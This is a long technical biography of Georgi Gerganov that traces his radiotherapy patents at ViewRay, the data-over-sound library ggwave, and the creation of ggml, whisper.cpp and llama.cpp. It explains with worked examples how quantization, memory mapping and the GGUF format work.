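# Georgi Gerganov: a professional biography of the engineer behind ggml, whisper.cpp and llama.cpp

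## Who is Georgi Gerganov, and what did he do before machine learning?

Georgi Gerganov is a software engineer in Sofia, Bulgaria. He wrote two widely used programs for running artificial intelligence on ordinary computers: whisper.cpp, which turns speech into text, and llama.cpp, which runs large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Both are built on ggml, a small library he wrote in the programming language C. The encyclopedia article *llama.cpp* dates the start of ggml to late September 2022 and the first release of llama.cpp to 10 March 2023, so he did the work that made his name in about six months. By then he had earned a physics degree, worked on radiotherapy software for years and built many hobby projects.

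A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, which are stored in a file and used to compute its output. *Inference* means running a trained model to get an output. *Local inference* means doing this on the user's own device instead of a company's servers, so the user needs a copy of the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, whatever their licence. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and LLaMA, a language model from Facebook's parent company Meta, are both *transformers*, a neural-network design made mostly of large matrix multiplications. A *tensor library*, such as ggml, is code that performs arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, the basic operation of neural networks. *Quantization* means storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to roughly a quarter and makes the model faster but somewhat less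 accurate.

In a March 2023 interview with Changelog, a software podcast, Gerganov called these networks "pretty simple" at the core: matrix operations, additions, multiplications "and stuff like this".

### Education

Gerganov has said little about his education. He told Changelog that he had been programming since high school, mostly as a hobby, and that he studied physics at university, took a master's in medical physics (the physics of medical imaging and radiation treatment), and then went to work in the software industry. The hosts hoped for a path that listeners could copy, but he didn't have one to offer. He said he felt "a bit weird" answering that sort of question and had simply found programming fun.

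He named no university in that interview and mentioned no prizes. Reports also credit him with a silver medal at the 2006 International Physics Olympiad and a programming prize in 2008, and link him to Sofia University, but it is safer to regard all three claims as unconfirmed. A matching name in a list of winners would not be quite enough to confirm a prize, because he shares his name with at least one other Bulgarian, a college basketball player born in 2003.

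### Radiotherapy software at ViewRay

The one employer on record for Gerganov in these years is ViewRay, an American maker of radiotherapy machines. The clearest evidence is *What We Do at ViewRay*, a blog post in which a ViewRay developer and Gerganov describe the company's software from a programmer's point of view. The developer introduces Gerganov as a "friend and colleague". The post does not give Gerganov's job title or start date.

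In conventional radiotherapy, planners use scans taken beforehand to fix the angles and shapes of the beams. The accelerator then delivers the dose mostly without imaging the patient, although breathing, heartbeat and digestion keep moving the organs. The tumour can drift out of the beam and get too little radiation, while healthy tissue can drift in and get radiation it should not have. ViewRay's machine, the MRIdian, scans the patient again on the day of treatment with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Its software, A3I, lines up the new scan with the old one, outlines the tumour and nearby organs, simulates the dose that the old plan would now deliver, and solves several large optimization problems to find better beams. During treatment, the scanner keeps supplying two-dimensional images, which the software uses to track the tumour, and the accelerator stops whenever the tumour leaves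 the beam's path.

All the heavy arithmetic runs in a single multithreaded C++ program on a powerful but conventional Linux computer. The team wrote most of the operators' interface in-house and used few outside packages. llama.cpp is similar in that it is also numerical C++ code that has to run fast on a local machine. However, the post describes the team's work without crediting individuals for specific parts, so it doesn't provide enough evidence to attribute these choices to Gerganov. ViewRay's *MRIdian Clinical Studies and Initial MRIdian A3i Clinical Experience to be Highlighted* (2022) announced presentations that included early use of the system with patients, for a radiation-oncology meeting in late October 2022, about a month after OpenAI released Whisper.

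The patents show his own part more clearly. *Single- and multi-modality alignment of medical images* (Gerganov and Kawrakow, 2018) describes a way to line up two three-dimensional scans of the same patient, so that staff can move the patient back to the position of the earlier scan. ViewRay owns the patent, which lists Gerganov in Sofia. The first, provisional application dates from 3 December 2013, so he was doing this work by then.

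The patented method aligns two scans without a step-by-step search. A simple search would slide one scan over the other, score the match at each position and keep moving in whichever direction improves the score. When organs have shifted between scans, the score has many small peaks, and the search gets stuck on the wrong one. The patented method instead uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Shifting a signal by a distance τ multiplies its transform at each frequency ω by e^(−iωτ), which changes each wave's phase (where the wave starts) but not its strength. The program transforms both scans, multiplies one result by the complex conjugate of the other, and divides out the strengths, which leaves only the phase differences. It then transforms back. If the second scan is an exact shifted copy of the first, the result is zero everywhere except for one spike, and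 the position of the spike gives the shift.

Scans of real patients are never exact copies, so the spike smears out. The published application, *Single- And Multi-Modality Alignment Of Medical Images*, handles this by taking every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) with more than nine tenths of the maximum intensity, choosing the one whose surroundings have the highest total intensity, and refining the position by finding the centre of mass there. The inventors compared the results with an exhaustive search on twelve datasets, some of which paired an MRI scan with a CT scan. Alignment along the length of the body was perfect in nine of the twelve. Across the body, many cases came within one voxel, or 1.5 millimetres, of the best position. The chest and abdomen gave the worst results, because organs there deform so much that no single shift can line everything up. The application suggests writing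 the program in C++, using the FFTW3 library for the Fourier transforms and multiple threads for speed.

Patent Leaderboard's *Georgi Gerganov* lists five American patents in his name, granted between July 2018 and October 2025. Three cover this alignment method. The other two concern MRI of whole volumes of the body and add a third inventor, James Dempsey. A related application, *Magnetic Resonance Volumetric Imaging* (Kawrykow, Dempsey and Gerganov, 2022), describes a method that begins with reference data collected by an MRI system while the patient's anatomy is moving. (The patent records spell Kawrakow's name both "Kawrakow" and "Kawrykow.") Gerganov's employment can't be dated from the grants, because patents take years to be granted, and the last of these came more than two years after he had founded his own company.

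Iwan Kawrakow, the co-inventor on all five patents, also hired Gerganov. Kawrakow is a physicist who moved from high-energy physics to radiation therapy research and later wrote many of llama.cpp's quantization methods. He has recalled Gerganov as the first member of a science team he built in Sofia. In 2025 he said he had hired Gerganov twelve or perhaps fifteen years earlier, which would mean between 2010 and 2013, but added that he did not remember. He did not name the company. His GitHub page lists ViewRay, with "Italy & Bulgaria" as his location, and the shared patents also suggest ViewRay, but neither source establishes whether the Sofia team belonged to ViewRay from the start.

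To plan a treatment, the software needs a table of how much dose each small piece of beam gives to each small piece of the patient. By Kawrakow's account, the table has billions of entries, and multiplying by it took up 99 percent of the computing time. He found that the best way to speed this up was to store the entries as 16-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. This was a use of quantization well before he applied it to language models. He did not say whether Gerganov worked on it.

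Neither the start nor the end of Gerganov's employment is well documented. He still had a day job in March 2023, since he told Changelog that he wrote the first version of llama.cpp on a Friday after coming home from work. He did not say where he worked.

### Hobby projects and data over sound

Gerganov describes his account on GitHub, the site where programmers publish and share code, as "full of random, geeky projects". Good First Issue's *ggerganov repositories*, an index of the account, counts 71 projects. It gives only the date of each project's last change, so it does not show when he began.

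Several of his GitHub projects are tools for the terminal, the text-only window where programmers type commands. One converts diagrams in the common Graphviz format into plain-text drawings. It last changed in June 2022 and has 506 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like. Another is a configuration for writing C++ in Vim, an old keyboard-operated text editor, and it changed as recently as June 2026. His GitHub profile includes the line "I like big .vimrc and I cannot lie", referring to the file that stores a user's Vim settings. Two other projects, whose descriptions begin "Poor man's", handle arithmetic on very large integers (last changed January 2019) and operations on two- and three-dimensional images (January 2022). Another project is a library that decodes Morse code.

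His best-known early projects send data as sound. One of them, wave-share, which he pinned to the top of his profile, shares files between nearby devices without a server. The files travel over WebRTC, a technology that connects two web browsers directly. The browsers must first exchange some connection details, normally through a server. In wave-share, one device plays those details through its speaker and the other picks them up with its microphone.

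wave-share uses ggwave or one of its prototypes. ggwave is the general-purpose library for this trick, and its GitHub repository dates from 29 November 2020. Its documentation, which ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces in full, explains the method closely enough to follow it through.

The sender first adds spare bytes to the message with a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correction scheme that lets a receiver rebuild the original when some of the data arrives damaged. How many it adds depends on the length of the message. The program then cuts the result into chunks of 4 bits. A chunk of 4 bits can have 16 values, and each value has its own tone. Six chunks go out at once, as six simultaneous tones, so the library needs 6 × 16 = 96 different frequencies. They lie 46.875 hertz apart, starting at 1,875 hertz. If the chunks are numbered from 0 to 5, chunk c with value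 v sounds at

1,875 + (16c + v) × 46.875 hertz.

The value 4 in chunk 0 is therefore sent as a tone at 2,062.5 hertz, and the same value in chunk 1 as a tone at 2,812.5 hertz. Because each chunk has its own band of frequencies, the receiver can tell the six tones apart even though they play at the same time. A second setting begins at 15,000 hertz, near the top of human hearing.

Special sounds mark the beginning and end of a transmission. A receiving device detects them, records what lies between, and applies a Fourier transform, as in the ViewRay patent, to find out which frequencies are present. It converts the frequencies back into the chunks, and the Reed–Solomon decoder then corrects errors and recovers the message. The transmission rate is 8 to 16 bytes a second, so a 100-byte message takes about 6 to 12 seconds. This is too slow for photographs but fast enough to send a web link or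 a password, or to pair two devices, and neither device needs a network connection.

Gerganov's ggwave library only produces and analyses raw sound waves, so programmers can connect it to a speaker and microphone through whatever audio system they have. This keeps the core small enough for microcontrollers, the tiny chips inside household gadgets, and the documentation includes examples for several of them. The desktop examples do rely on an outside library for audio. Gerganov also made many ways to try ggwave, including browser demonstrations, a phone app called Waver, a web service that returns a message as a sound file, and an example that transmits through a PC's built-in speaker.

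He carried the same preferences into whisper.cpp and llama.cpp. He told Changelog that he likes his projects "super-minimal and without any third-party dependencies". On installation, he said he had learned from experience with open-source projects of this type that "every extra step that you add, it will push people away." He did not follow these preferences absolutely. The ViewRay patent includes the use of FFTW3, a third-party library, though at work that choice may not have been his.

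ggwave did find an audience, with 7,685 stars in Good First Issue's count. It did not find many co-authors. By the figures in ecosyste.ms, ten people had contributed 474 changes to the code by 2025, and one of the ten, almost certainly Gerganov, had made all but a dozen. He said himself that his earlier projects had involved few outside contributions, and that he was still wondering why whisper.cpp and llama.cpp attracted so many.

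## How did ggml and whisper.cpp come about?

On his GitHub sponsorship page, *Become a sponsor to Georgi Gerganov*, Gerganov gave two reasons for starting ggml in September 2022: he had machine-learning problems to solve at his day job, and he wanted to practise C, having mostly written C++ until then. He did not start it to run neural networks. He told Changelog that he was a "non-AI-believer" at the time and used to wonder why people wasted so much effort on neural networks, which he called a "totally ignorant point of view" because he had never looked into the details.

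The library's early features fit his account. In March 2023, the project's GitHub page, *ggml*, listed two optimizers, ADAM and L-BFGS, which fit a model's parameters to data. A program that only runs trained models doesn't need optimizers, so he was probably writing a general tool for machine learning. He had also just moved from Linux to a computer with Apple's M1 chip, and he wanted to learn how to program its processor efficiently.

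### One week in September 2022

Gerganov created the ggml repository on Sunday 18 September 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *ggml*, which reproduces GitHub's data. He may have started writing the code earlier. Some press accounts wrongly date ggml to March 2023, when llama.cpp appeared. Ecosyste.ms' *Port of OpenAI's Whisper model in C/C++* dates the whisper.cpp repository to Sunday 25 September 2022.

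Gerganov has named LibNC, a tensor library by Fabrice Bellard, the French programmer known for the video tool FFmpeg, as an inspiration for ggml. Before writing whisper.cpp, he decided to try a transformer on ggml and chose GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. He followed an illustrated tutorial and got the model to generate text. He then posted the result on Reddit, and perhaps on the programmers' forum Hacker News, and got "basically no interest".

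GPT-2 was three years old by then, and a programmer called Viznut had already put a C-only version on GitHub in February 2021, which Ecosyste.ms' *Viznut's C-only GPT-2 implementation* lists with just 49 stars. Gerganov's version was fast. By March 2023 he was reporting 5 milliseconds per token (a word or piece of a word) for the smallest GPT-2 on his MacBook, or about 200 tokens a second, and 42 milliseconds for the largest, or about 24 tokens a second.

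OpenAI released Whisper on 21 September, which he remembers as a day or two after his post. He compared OpenAI's code with his own and judged that he had already written about 90 percent of what he needed, because Whisper's transformer is so similar to GPT-2. He expected a version for ordinary processors to be slow and not very useful, since everyone else was running Whisper on graphics cards (GPUs), but he tried it anyway and published whisper.cpp four days after Whisper came out.

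### How ggml works

*Introduction to ggml* (2024), a guide that Gerganov co-wrote for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, demonstrates the library by multiplying two small matrices. Matrix A has the rows (2, 8), (5, 1), (4, 2) and (8, 6), and matrix B has the rows (10, 5), (9, 9) and (5, 4). The program pairs every row of A with every row of B, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products. The first pair gives 2 × 10 + 8 × 5 = 60.

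The multiplication takes one line in PyTorch, the Python library OpenAI used for its Whisper code. In ggml, the programmer must first work out how much memory it needs. A holds 8 numbers, B holds 6 and the result will hold 12. At 4 bytes each, that makes 104 bytes. The guide adds space for a description of each matrix and for the list of operations, plus 1,024 bytes to spare. The library reserves a block of this total size, called a *context*, and the programmer copies A and B into it.

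Next the programmer calls the multiplication function, `ggml_mul_mat`. It sets aside an empty tensor for the result and records that its contents will come from multiplying A and B, but does no arithmetic yet. A second function traces everything the result depends on and arranges it into a *graph*, which sets the order of the work. Here the graph has two inputs and one operation, the multiplication. A transformer's graph has many operations, most of which use the results of earlier ones.

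Only when the programmer asks for the graph does ggml compute anything. It then fills in the result:

| | (2, 8) | (5, 1) | (4, 2) | (8, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(10, 5)** | 60 | 55 | 50 | 110 |
| **(9, 9)** | 90 | 54 | 54 | 126 |
| **(5, 4)** | 42 | 29 | 28 | 64 |

The programmer reads the numbers out and frees the context, which releases all the memory at once.

This is a lot of work for twelve numbers, but it helps with large models. Because ggml has the whole graph before it starts calculating, it can reuse the memory of intermediate results that are no longer needed. The first version was simpler. *ggml 101* (2023), a walk-through of the original code, explains that the start-up function reserved one pool of memory for all the tensors. Both designs avoid repeatedly requesting memory from the operating system during a calculation, which would slow it down.

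Gerganov sped up the arithmetic with multiple threads and vector instructions. The twelve results above are independent, so several threads can compute different ones at the same time. Within each thread, ggml uses vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. On Apple's chips these are called ARM NEON, and one NEON instruction can multiply four 32-bit numbers by four others. Gerganov said the tricky part was loading and storing the data efficiently, and that he was no expert. On Intel and AMD processors, ggml uses similar instructions called AVX.

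On a Mac, ggml multiplies large matrices using Accelerate, Apple's math library. Early documentation for whisper.cpp attributes Accelerate's speed to AMX, a matrix coprocessor in Apple's chips. Gerganov was less certain when Changelog asked him about it. He thought AMX was responsible, but added, "I don't really care, it's just fast".

ggml is much harder to program with than PyTorch. The guide warns that it may require deep knowledge of low-level programming and that new versions may break existing code. In March 2023 Gerganov called ggml "a beginner level framework" and advised anyone building a serious product to use an established one. Many developers used ggml anyway, and by August 2024 the guide listed Ollama, LM Studio and GPT4All, all popular programs for running language models at home, among the projects using it.

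### What whisper.cpp does

Gerganov thought "reimplementation" described whisper.cpp more accurately than the usual term, "port", because he wrote new code to do Whisper's calculations instead of translating OpenAI's program line by line. He kept OpenAI's released weights unchanged. A Python script converts them into a single file that also holds the vocabulary and the model's settings. This file format was a forerunner of GGUF, which llama.cpp reads now. Users could download files that he had already converted, so they did not need Python.

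Whisper first turns a recording into a spectrogram, a table of how strong each band of frequencies is at each moment. The transformer's *encoder* then processes the spectrogram, and its *decoder* writes the transcript one token at a time. In the example output in the first set of instructions, Gerganov's *whisper.cpp* (2022), the program transcribed an 11-second clip of President Kennedy in 1.08 seconds and spent 0.88 of them in the encoder. Accelerate helps most with multiplying very large matrices, which the encoder does.

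This first version transcribed only English, gave no timestamps and accepted only one type of sound file. Gerganov was adding other languages by 28 September and support for the Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, by 5 October, according to the file dates in *Port of OpenAI's Whisper model in C/C++* (2022), a copy of the repository from early October. He also cut the program's memory use, from about 800 megabytes at first to about 430 by March 2023 for the second-smallest model.

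### Why it spread

After downloading the whisper.cpp code, a user could compile the program, fetch a 142-megabyte model and transcribe the sample recordings with one command, `make base.en`. Gerganov stressed this simplicity when he announced the project in a *Show HN* post on Hacker News in December 2022. The program had under 8,000 lines of code in two files, used no outside libraries, and ran on an iPhone, on a Raspberry Pi and inside a web page.

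People who reply to an announcement like this tend to be enthusiasts, so their praise is weak evidence of how well the program worked for everyone. Their complaints about the alternatives are more informative. Several were tired of installing large Python packages and finding compatible versions of Nvidia's software just to run a model someone else had trained. One Windows user had whisper.cpp running in a minute. Another took about an hour, partly because whisper.cpp used no outside libraries, so recordings had to be converted with a separate program first.

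Speed was the other attraction, especially on Macs. One of the Changelog hosts had transcribed an episode of the show on his Mac with OpenAI's code, which took about 20 hours. With whisper.cpp, the same episode took 4 to 5 minutes.

That makes whisper.cpp 240 to 300 times faster, far more than the 2 to 3 times Gerganov claimed in his announcement, where he compared it with OpenAI's code on his own MacBook. He also told Changelog that people were "comparing a little bit apples to oranges", because the two programs used different default methods for selecting words.

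At each step, the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Greedy decoding* picks the most probable token. *Beam search* keeps several partial transcripts, extends each one, and retains those with the highest overall probability. Suppose a recording could be "I scream" or "ice cream". The model gives "I" a probability of 0.6 and "ice" 0.4. After "I", it gives "scream" 0.5, and after "ice", it gives "cream" 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "I" and ends up with "I scream", which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Beam search with two partial transcripts also keeps "ice", so it ends up with "ice cream", which has a higher probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

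Beam search can therefore find a better transcript, but it takes more computation. OpenAI's code used it by default, while whisper.cpp at first had only greedy decoding. The extra computation can explain only a small part of the host's result, because keeping five partial transcripts requires about five times as much computation in the decoder but no more in the encoder.

The rest of the gap could have had several causes. Gerganov believed that OpenAI's code did not yet make good use of Apple's chips. The host thought he had used the "median model" with OpenAI's code, presumably the medium one, and did not say which size he had used with whisper.cpp. The medium model's file is about ten times the size of the one used in Gerganov's one-line demonstration. The host also said that he might have been "doing it wrong". A fair test would have used the same model and decoding method on several recordings,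 and compared the transcripts' accuracy too. The host's figures show what a newcomer could experience by following each project's basic instructions, which probably mattered more to whisper.cpp's popularity than a careful benchmark would have.

By March 2023 Gerganov was less sceptical of AI. He told Changelog that it was now "hard to ignore" and seemed to be working. He still found Whisper much more useful than language models, because it solved a well-defined problem and solved it well.

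### whisper.cpp in 2026

Contributors have since extended whisper.cpp well beyond Gerganov's original plan. He had avoided GPUs because programming them meant learning complicated frameworks, but a release in November 2023 could run all of Whisper on Nvidia and Apple GPUs and included an efficient beam search. Version 1.9.6 came out on 24 November 2026. Local Model Watch's *whisper.cpp v1.9.6リリース* (2026) describes its improvements for Nvidia, Apple and mobile GPUs and its fix for timestamps that ran past the end of a recording.

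The program is no longer only for Whisper. *whisper.cpp 1.9.0 и 1.9.1* (2026), a Russian news item, reports that the June 2026 releases added support for Parakeet, a speech recognition model from Nvidia. The Changelog hosts had asked Gerganov for a way to label who is speaking, and he thought it unlikely because Whisper was not designed for it. On 1 October 2026, a contributor proposed adding a separate Nvidia model that does this, according to *ggml-org/whisper.cpp*, SemanticDiff's list of proposed changes to the code.

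Praat, a program that linguists use to analyse speech, also transcribes recordings with whisper.cpp (Shchupak, 2026, *whisper.cpp*, Praat manual). CJ Pais, who maintains a dictation app called Handy, was frustrated by how few good options there were for adding speech recognition to a desktop program. Pais used ggml to build a new competitor to whisper.cpp. The library runs more than 60 speech models and can more or less replace whisper.cpp (Pais, 2026, *transcribe.cpp*).

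## How did llama.cpp put a large language model on a laptop?

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Gerganov already had most of what he needed to run them. A few days earlier he had got 4-bit quantization working in ggml as an experiment for Whisper, and he had written ggml code for GPT-J, an older open-weight language model with a similar design. He calculated that the largest LLaMA model would need about 40 gigabytes of memory. He told Changelog that he remembered thinking, "So this can run on a MacBook. Why not do it?"

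He published the first version on Friday 10 March. In the first instructions, llama.cpp's *Create README.md*, he wrote, "This was hacked in an evening - I have no idea if it works correctly." The instructions include the output of a sample run, with a random seed that looks like a timestamp from the computer's clock. If so, he ran it at 9:30 p.m. Sofia time. The seed in a slightly later version, llama.cpp's *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, corresponds to 12:07 a.m.

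At first the program did not quite work, and Gerganov warned that its text started well but usually stopped making sense after 30 to 40 tokens. Judging by the two printouts, he had probably left a setting from GPT-J in the code by accident and fixed it within hours. LLaMA encodes word order by rotating pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position. Each of its attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another, works with 128 such numbers. The 9:30 run rotated only 64 of them, as GPT-J does, while the midnight run rotated all 128. By then the warning was gone, and the sample was a 512-token text about building a website, which was very repetitive but stayed grammatical and on topic.

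At first only the smallest LLaMA worked. Meta had split the larger ones across several files, and Gerganov had not yet figured out how to merge the pieces. There was no Windows version, and quantized models ran only on Apple's chips.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023) that LLaMA's weights came with strict terms that allowed research but not commercial use. Within days of LLaMA's announcement, someone posted an unofficial download link on the model's own GitHub page. Gerganov told Changelog that he had submitted a form for access and read the terms, but did not say whether Meta had approved his request. "I'm not distributing it, so I think that's totally fine," he said. He had offered converted model files for download with whisper.cpp, but llama.cpp's users had to obtain the LLaMA weights themselves.

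### How 4-bit quantization works

At 16 bits each, 65 billion weights take up 130 gigabytes, more than any MacBook of the time could hold in memory. At 4 bits each, they take up 32.5 gigabytes. Gerganov's estimate of 40 gigabytes was higher because the 4-bit numbers have to be stored with extra information about their scale.

The code change *ggml : introduce structs for the q4 data blocks*, which Gerganov co-wrote, shows how llama.cpp stores weights in 4 bits. The program groups the weights into blocks of 32. In each block, it finds the weight furthest from zero and divides its absolute value by 7 to get the block's scale. It then divides every weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. The result is always between −7 and 7, so it fits into 4 bits. To recover a weight, the program multiplies the whole number by the scale.

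Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.7. The scale is then 0.1, and four of the block's weights might come out like this:

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 |
| −0.48 | −4.8 | −5 | −0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 |

No weight in this block can be off by more than 0.05, half the scale. But if the largest weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1.0, and the other three weights in the table would all become zero. Each small block has its own scale so that one unusually large weight can spoil the precision of only 31 others.

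The scale is a 32-bit number, so a block takes 32 × 4 + 32 = 160 bits, or 5 bits per weight. 65 billion weights therefore take 40.6 gigabytes, very close to Gerganov's estimate.

The format also makes the arithmetic faster. The early code quantized the model's intermediate results the same way as its weights. To multiply a block of weights by a block of intermediate results, it could multiply the small whole numbers, add up the products, and apply the two scales once at the end.

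On the first day, Gerganov wrote that he didn't know how much quantization hurt the quality of the text. By May 2023 the project had measured the effect using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real text. A model with a perplexity of 6 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were guessing among six equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In llama.cpp's table, going from 16 bits to the 4-bit format raised perplexity from 5.91 to 6.16 for the 7-billion-weight model and from 5.25 to 5.39 for the 13-billion-weight model.

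The larger model, quantized to 4 bits, therefore predicted text better than the smaller one at 16 bits, and it needed less space, just under 8 gigabytes against 13. This made a large quantized model the better choice for someone with a fixed amount of memory.

### Why memory limits the speed

Quantization also makes the model faster, because a laptop generating text spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. For each token, the processor has to read practically every weight in the model, and it uses each one for only a single multiplication and addition.

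This sets an upper limit on speed. At 5 bits each, 7 billion weights take up about 4.4 gigabytes. A MacBook with Apple's M2 chip can read 100 gigabytes per second from memory, so it can read all the weights, and therefore generate a token, at most 100 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 23 times a second. With 16-bit weights, the limit would be about 7 tokens a second. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recommended the essay *How is LLaMa.cpp possible?*, he put the actual speed of the 7-billion-weight model on a MacBook at about 16 tokens a second.

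In a comment that Willison quoted in August 2023, Karpathy compared the M2 with the A100, an Nvidia chip for data centres. The A100 can do about 200 times as much arithmetic per second, but it reads memory only about 20 times as fast. For one person generating one text, the laptop should therefore be only about 20 times slower. A company serving many users gets more out of the A100, because the chip can read a weight once and use it for many requests.

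The project's measurements fit this explanation. With the 16-bit model, doubling the threads from four to eight cut the time per token only from 128 to 123 milliseconds, so more computing power hardly helped. Switching to 4 bits cut it to 44 milliseconds. With eight threads, both versions read roughly 100 gigabytes of weights per second.

### The first weeks

Willison ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop on the night of the release. By the next morning the 13-billion-weight model worked too, so someone had worked out how to merge the files. Meta had reported that this model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and Willison had expected to wait years before running anything like GPT-3 at home.

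On 12 March Artem Andreenko ran the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi 4, at about 10 seconds per token. The board had 4 gigabytes of memory, slightly less than the model needed, which probably slowed it down. The next day Anish Thite ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. Both were too slow for practical use, but they showed how little hardware the program required.

Gerganov was calmer about it than his interviewers. He told Changelog he was "mostly doing it for fun". He thought running language models on Apple's chips was still not a great idea because the efficiency was "not quite there yet", though he guessed that in a year ordinary processors might do what GPUs could already do. He didn't want to spend much time on whisper.cpp and llama.cpp, and hoped to get them to a state where other people were helping out so he could do other things. In mid-March he added to llama.cpp's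 instructions that new features would probably come "mostly through community contributions". He also asked readers not to judge the LLaMA models by his program's output, since for all he knew it could be "completely wrong".

### Memory mapping and the 6-gigabyte claim

One of the first big contributions changed how llama.cpp loads a model. Originally, it copied the weights from the file into its own memory. The operating system also keeps recently read files in spare memory, called the *cache*, so the same weights could take up space twice. With *memory mapping*, the operating system makes the file available to the program as if it were already in memory, and fetches each part from disk when the program first needs it. This avoids the second copy. If the user restarts the program, the weights may still be in the cache, in which case the model is ready almost at once.

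Justine Tunney, a programmer who had volunteered for the project, described the work in a blog post on 5 April 2023. A contributor called apaz-cli started it. The first attempt used memory mapping but still copied the weights, and made loading only 18 percent faster. Tunney realized that the real benefit would come from not copying the weights at all, and wrote a prototype to prove it. The prototype took everything the program built in memory during loading and saved it to a 13-gigabyte file, which later runs mapped. In the notes to llama.cpp's *Implement prototype for instant mmap() loading*, Tunney reported that a $1,000 computer could then load the 16-bit version of the smallest LLaMA and generate a token in one second.

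Tunney called this code an "abomination" and later discarded it. The proper solution was to store the weights on disk in the layout the program needs in memory. Another contributor, known as slaren, noticed that the smallest LLaMA's weights already had this layout, and wrote the first memory-mapping code that went into the main version. A third, oKatanaaa, did most of the work to make it run on Windows. Tunney then designed a new file format for the larger models. For the largest LLaMA, the new conversion program joined eight 4.8-gigabyte files into one. By Tunney's figures, models now loaded 100 times faster and needed half as much memory.

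Some users overestimated the saving. With memory mapping, a model with 30 billion weights seemed to run in less than 6 gigabytes, and people in a discussion on the project's GitHub page concluded that the program was reading only the weights it needed for a given text. Jeremy Howard (2023), who teaches courses on neural networks, explained why this was wrong. A transformer's matrix multiplications use every weight for every token. One exception is the table that turns tokens into numbers, where the program looks up only the rows it needs, but that table is a small part of the model. At 4 bits each, 30 billion weights take up 15 gigabytes, even before counting the scales. The operating system was counting most of that memory as cache rather than as the program's own.

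A computer with only 6 gigabytes of memory would have to fetch most of the weights from disk again for every token, making the program extremely slow. Tunney gave a more realistic figure in the post, writing that the model took up 20 gigabytes and should run comfortably on a PC with 32.

### Who deserved credit for memory mapping?

Tunney and slaren disagreed about how their joint work came about. Tunney later published a file that gives both accounts, quoting slaren's.

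According to slaren, Tunney's prototype was unworkable in a real program, and he found he could do the job properly by changing 10 to 20 lines. He discussed this with Tunney and named her as co-author of his proposed change, although she had not written any of it. She then submitted her own proposal and asked him to close his. He did so and left her chat group.

According to Tunney, her proposal contained both people's work, and she asked the project to merge it so that the code's history kept both names. She says slaren left without telling her he was upset, then complained about her on the forum 4chan and made false accusations. The project removed her as a collaborator. She says she wrote the April blog post partly to give slaren more recognition, and that he eventually apologized.

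They mostly agree about who wrote what. In her post, Tunney credits slaren with adding memory mapping and claims only the new file format for herself. The dispute is mainly about whether she treated him fairly when she combined their work. She continued to build on llama.cpp with llamafile, which packs a model and the software to run it into a single file. In a comment on *Portable LLMs with llamafile*, daroc (2024), an editor at the Linux news site LWN, noted that llamafile contains a copy of llama.cpp and sends improvements back to it.

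### Kawrakow's quantization methods

Iwan Kawrakow, who had once hired Gerganov, joined the project after Gerganov started talking about language models and quantization over beers with him in Sofia. Kawrakow has recalled an early discovery that the same quantized model gave much better results when a standard mathematics library did the multiplications. The library used full floating-point numbers, whereas llama.cpp's own code also cut the intermediate results to 4 bits, which lost too much precision. Gerganov then added 5-bit and 8-bit formats.

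In *QX_4 quantization* (29 April 2023), Kawrakow proposed quantizing the scales as well. He grouped 128 weights into a "super-block" with one 16-bit scale, and gave each group of eight weights within it a smaller, quantized scale. He expected this to help most at 2 and 3 bits per weight, but it also beat two of the existing 4-bit formats.

The idea led to a family of formats called k-quants. In the 4-bit k-quant, a super-block has 256 weights in eight blocks of 32. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, which lets the stored numbers start from the block's lowest value instead of being centred on zero. Two 16-bit numbers then set the range for all the scales and all the minimums. The total is

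256 × 4 + 8 × (6 + 6) + 2 × 16 = 1,152 bits,

or 4.5 bits per weight. An earlier ggml format that also stored a scale and a minimum for every 32 weights needed 6.

A small error in one weight can matter more than a large error in another, so the rounded values that best reproduce the original weights do not necessarily give the best model. Kawrakow worked out how to find the closest match exactly, but in his early tests it gave a worse model than a rougher search that stopped partway. Later methods use an *importance matrix*, which records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. Some of Kawrakow's later formats need only about 3 bits per weight.

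He has since continued this work in his own fork, a separate version of llama.cpp. In 2025 he said the fork ran calculations with some quantized formats up to seven times faster on ordinary processors than the main project did.

### GPUs, GGUF and applications

The first llama.cpp ran only on the computer's main processor. By mid-2023, llama.cpp's *Inference of LLaMA model in pure C/C++* listed support for GPUs from Nvidia, Apple and other makers. The code for Apple GPUs dates from 4 June, according to the file list in llama.cpp (2023). Graphics cards have much faster memory than most laptops, so they raise the limit on tokens per second if the model fits on the card.

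The rapid changes were hard on users. The developers changed the quantized formats twice in May 2023 alone, each time breaking existing model files. In *llama.cpp breaks quantized ggml file format*, posted on a page offering one such model, a user called Waldschrat complained that nobody had provided a way to convert the old files. People new to the field would have to quantize the original model again, so Waldschrat asked for someone to upload a new version. A volunteer uploaded one and soon had to upload another.

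The project introduced GGUF in August 2023 to make such breaks rarer. Files in the older format began with a list of unnamed settings, such as the number of layers, and the program's code had to specify what each number meant. Adding a setting could make existing files unreadable. GGUF names every setting, so developers can add new ones without breaking existing files. Its layout also suits memory mapping.

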